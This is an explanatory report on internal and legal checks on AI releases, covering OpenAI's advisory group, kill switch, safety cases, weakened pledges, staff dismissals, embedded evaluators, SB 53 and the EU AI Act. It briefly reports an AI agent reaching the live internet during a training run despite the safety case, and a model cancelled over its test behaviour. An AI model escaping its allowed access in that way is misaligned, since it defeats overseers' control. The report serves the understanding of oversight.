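| Published safety promises | The company that made them | Yes, until the company changes them | Contributed to the delay of GPT-6 Astra |
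| Resignation or public warning | Any employee | No | No known case |
| Evaluators inside the company | Groups that the company invites | No, but they can publish findings | No known case |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | No, it provides for fines | No |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Yes, within the EU | The power dates from August 2026 |

### The board that Microsoft reportedly bypassed

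Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required one. A model that reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Microsoft said they had used this process for GPT-4.

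Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. The account comes from a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

Microsoft's statement to the British government could still be true, since the board may have reviewed GPT-4 before its public launch in March 2023. But if the report is right, some members of the public used the model before the board had approved it. Microsoft already had the model and owned the search engine, so it could start without anyone's help. A joint board can stop a partner from releasing a model only if the partner cannot get a working copy until the board agrees.

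Most complaints about early releases concern OpenAI's haste, but in this case OpenAI advised caution, and a larger company that wanted to improve its search engine ignored the advice.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's internal reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group, cannot delay a launch by withholding their recommendation. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, may decide without it. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, chooses the chair and makes the final decision on each release.

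Under the framework, the group should also aim for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when a better filter would solve the problem, but it gives less support to a reviewer who thinks the only adequate remedy is to delay the release.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the group without a veto. One person is then clearly responsible for the decision, and reviewers may be franker if their advice alone cannot cancel a product. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, so an override should leave a record inside the company. Google's release of Bard over its reviewers' objections shows why such a record matters, since it is still unclear whether senior leaders saw the reviewers' conclusion.

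The board's Safety and Security Committee is the one internal body above the chief executive. The board can reverse a release decision or order a different course, but only if it hears about the problem in time. When OpenAI created the advisory group in December 2023, it promised to send the group's reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors", as ETV Bharat reported. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for reports. If the committee has to ask, it may learn of an objection only after the release, when a reversal means withdrawing a product that customers already use.

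OpenAI has cancelled one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behaviour in tests, but it is not publicly known whether the advisory group recommended this. If the leadership always follows the group's advice, the group is a strong check on releases even without a veto. Outsiders could find out whether the leadership does this if OpenAI published how often it had rejected the group's recommendations.

### Staged reviews and safety cases

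In November 2026, OpenAI described two safety reviews that give researchers more opportunities to object: one before employees use a model in their ordinary work and one before customers get it. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The advisory group can check the decisions at each stage but is not required to.

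Early reviews make it easier for a company to accept a researcher's objections, though they do not change who makes the final decision. If a safety researcher finds a problem before employees start using a model, the company has to change a research plan to address it. By a week before launch, the company may already have promised the model to customers.

OpenAI has also built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. If the Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

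The switch solves only part of the problem. When an agent reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring quickly triggered an alert, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the work. If most of that time was spent deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time.

Any OpenAI employee can now also propose that the company publish an account of a misbehaving model, and the advisory group decides if people disagree. A researcher who has no say over a release could use this to make a fault public without leaking it, unless the group decides against it.

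A safety case could change more, because it requires the developer to show that the risk is acceptable. In an ordinary review, a researcher who objects has to persuade executives that the model is dangerous. Missing tests count against release under a safety case, which would help a researcher who objects that nobody has tested the model enough to know whether it is dangerous.

In nuclear power, a regulator judges whether a safety case is good enough, but OpenAI judges its own. Its safety case for the September training run wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI admits that safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Its guidelines so far concern training runs, and it was still writing the full framework in September.

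### Promises that companies can rewrite

A researcher's objection to a release is stronger if the release would break a promise the company has made. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened such promises.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework replaced the old limit of a "medium" score with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a more dangerous model. It also added a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may make the change only if:

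- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to show this

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a careless rival raises the danger to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to a changed "frontier landscape". The clause is narrower than some reports suggested, since it does not let OpenAI drop all its safeguards because a rival has none.

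Staying safer than the rival is still a weak condition by itself. Suppose a rival's filters stop 80% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 99%. If the filters fail independently, an attacker who tries both models gets through at least one of them 21% of the time. If OpenAI weakens its filters to stop only 85%, they still stop more attackers than the rival's, but the attacker now succeeds 32% of the time. The condition about overall risk should forbid this change, but OpenAI itself judges whether it does, so a safety researcher who disagreed could again only advise.

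The 2025 framework had a firmer rule for "Critical" models, under which OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. When GPT-6 Astra reached it for hacking in 2026, OpenAI held the model back for only a few weeks. The threshold therefore slowed a release, which is more than most internal objections are known to have done, but the strictness of the halt depended on a standard that OpenAI set itself.

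Anthropic originally promised to pause until the required protections were ready. The version it adopted in February 2026 separates the safeguards Anthropic will put in place by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, and leaves its executives to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace.

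A researcher at Anthropic who objects to a release now has to convince executives that going ahead is too dangerous overall, including when compared with letting a rival lead. Under the old promise, it was enough to show that a required protection was not ready.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" in an article excerpted on the institute's website. She also thought that Anthropic's policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as fraud and ordinary chatbot errors. A stricter promise to pause would not have addressed that criticism.

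Anthropic later paused the general release of new frontier models under the looser policy, so a company can still delay a release after weakening a promise. A promise Anthropic expects to keep may be worth more than a strict one it would abandon under pressure. But the pause depended on what the executives wanted in November, and an employee could not have demanded it.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published grades from seven outside reviewers, who found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and its panel included prominent critics of the companies, so the low grades (the highest was Anthropic's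 C+) partly reflect their outlook. It is much easier to check whether a company has removed a written commitment.

OpenAI has since proposed a way to make developers keep such promises. In late November it called for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. If all the leading companies agreed, none of them would need a clause about careless rivals. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a model would pass, and whether it would ever stop a developer depends on those details.

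### Resigning and speaking out

An employee who has lost the argument inside the company can leave and explain why. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much smarter than people, did so in May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o. He wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike soon joined Anthropic. He objected to the company's priorities but did not ask it to withdraw GPT-4o.

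A resignation draws attention, but it also removes a critic from the meetings where the company decides on its next release. The threat of resignation may be more useful. OpenAI needs researchers that its rivals would gladly hire, and its pause in August 2026 may have kept some of them from leaving.

By the time Leike left OpenAI, the company had asked staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and people who broke them risked losing valuable shares. After protests, OpenAI said it would release former employees from these agreements.

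In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements, they said, let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked for protection from retaliation and for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Six of the 13 withheld their names, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

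Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed, credited the company with changing the agreements but warned that employees might still fear being "fired and sued for damages". OpenAI answered that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

The letter's signatories wanted to make it safer for others to object. They were not trying to stop a release, and the letter did not stop one. California later adopted part of what they had asked for.

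### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The three replied with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committee, advisory group and Mission Advisory Council.

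Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He also said that "talking to METR" was his job. In a letter, Korbak and colleagues add that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation during the investigation itself.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI knew about and supported this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

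Wang, whose case did not involve an outside group, had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking information to a news site about new, harder-to-monitor model designs. They had heard a rumour about a memo to the board, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

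OpenAI disputed their account. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that its work required a high degree of trust. The Associated Press notes that the company did not give more detailed reasons. Balesni maintained that they had been "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

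The researchers' account is much more detailed, so it is easier to check in principle, but they have an obvious interest in how people see their conduct. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the same secrets. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the policies were clear. If OpenAI had a written rule that Korbak broke, it could publish the rule without publishing what he told METR.

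Neither side connects the dismissals to an objection to a particular release, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for opposing a launch. The dismissals may still make opposition less likely. Safety staff often need outside experts to judge whether a danger is real, and employees who do not know which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them. The three dismissed employees asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups, which the company could do even if it was right to dismiss them.

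### Evaluators inside the company

Their letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside auditors into the company. Six weeks later OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. They cannot veto a release, but they can publish what they find, which makes it harder for executives to quietly ignore a warning.

Apollo's terms let it speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that if anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried engineer therefore could not take an objection to Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

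Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI's models seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. The models, by contrast, get access to Slack when employees begin using them for ordinary work.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for getting a formal statement from the company about something they have learned informally. These features are reasonable for a pilot, but they leave OpenAI in control of which people and evidence the assessors see, and it could end the programme after an unwelcome report.

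### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of the companies' voluntary practices compulsory. A developer with revenue above $500 million that trains a very large model must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

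This gives a safety framework some legal force. A company that releases a model in breach of its own rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone would not deter a profitable release, though the publicity and lawsuits might. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety or let an official halt a release.

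The law's whistle-blower protections distinguish safety staff from builders. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

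An engineer who only trains models may fall outside this protection. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal. SB 53 also does not list journalists or non-profits among those an employee may report to. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for what he told METR, this part of the law would not obviously have protected him, even though he was a safety researcher.

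The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers do not need approval before a release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. The Act also extends the EU's general whistle-blower rules to people who report violations, and those rules sometimes protect a person who goes public about an imminent danger.

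The Commission's power stops at the EU's borders, so a company could withdraw a model in Europe and keep selling it elsewhere. The Commission also has to find out about a danger before it can act. OpenAI publishes a separate governance framework explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules, where it says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation. A regulator relying on OpenAI's assessments would therefore learn least about the risk of manipulation.

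European regulators have already delayed chatbots over privacy. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about a month in 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. That June, Google postponed Bard's EU launch because Ireland's regulator wanted more information about privacy, and the launch went ahead a month later. Google had overruled its own reviewers to launch Bard in the United States and Britain, but it waited for the Irish regulator, which was independent of the company and could enforce its demands.

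American officials have had some influence without the power to stop a release. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, and technology leaders, including OpenAI's, signed a voluntary safety pledge with President Trump in autumn 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A company can refuse a request or leave a voluntary pledge when complying would hurt its business. OpenAI has asked for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments.

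A compulsory government review of up to 30 days would give objectors a fixed period to raise their concerns with someone outside the company, which they now lack. Under a simple model of testing in which a fault takes 60 days to find on average, reviewers would have only a 39% chance of finding it in 30 days. They would do much better if safety staff could tell them confidentially where to look and which tests were unfinished. They would also need the power to extend the review or block the release, because otherwise a company could wait out the 30 days and launch the model whatever they found.
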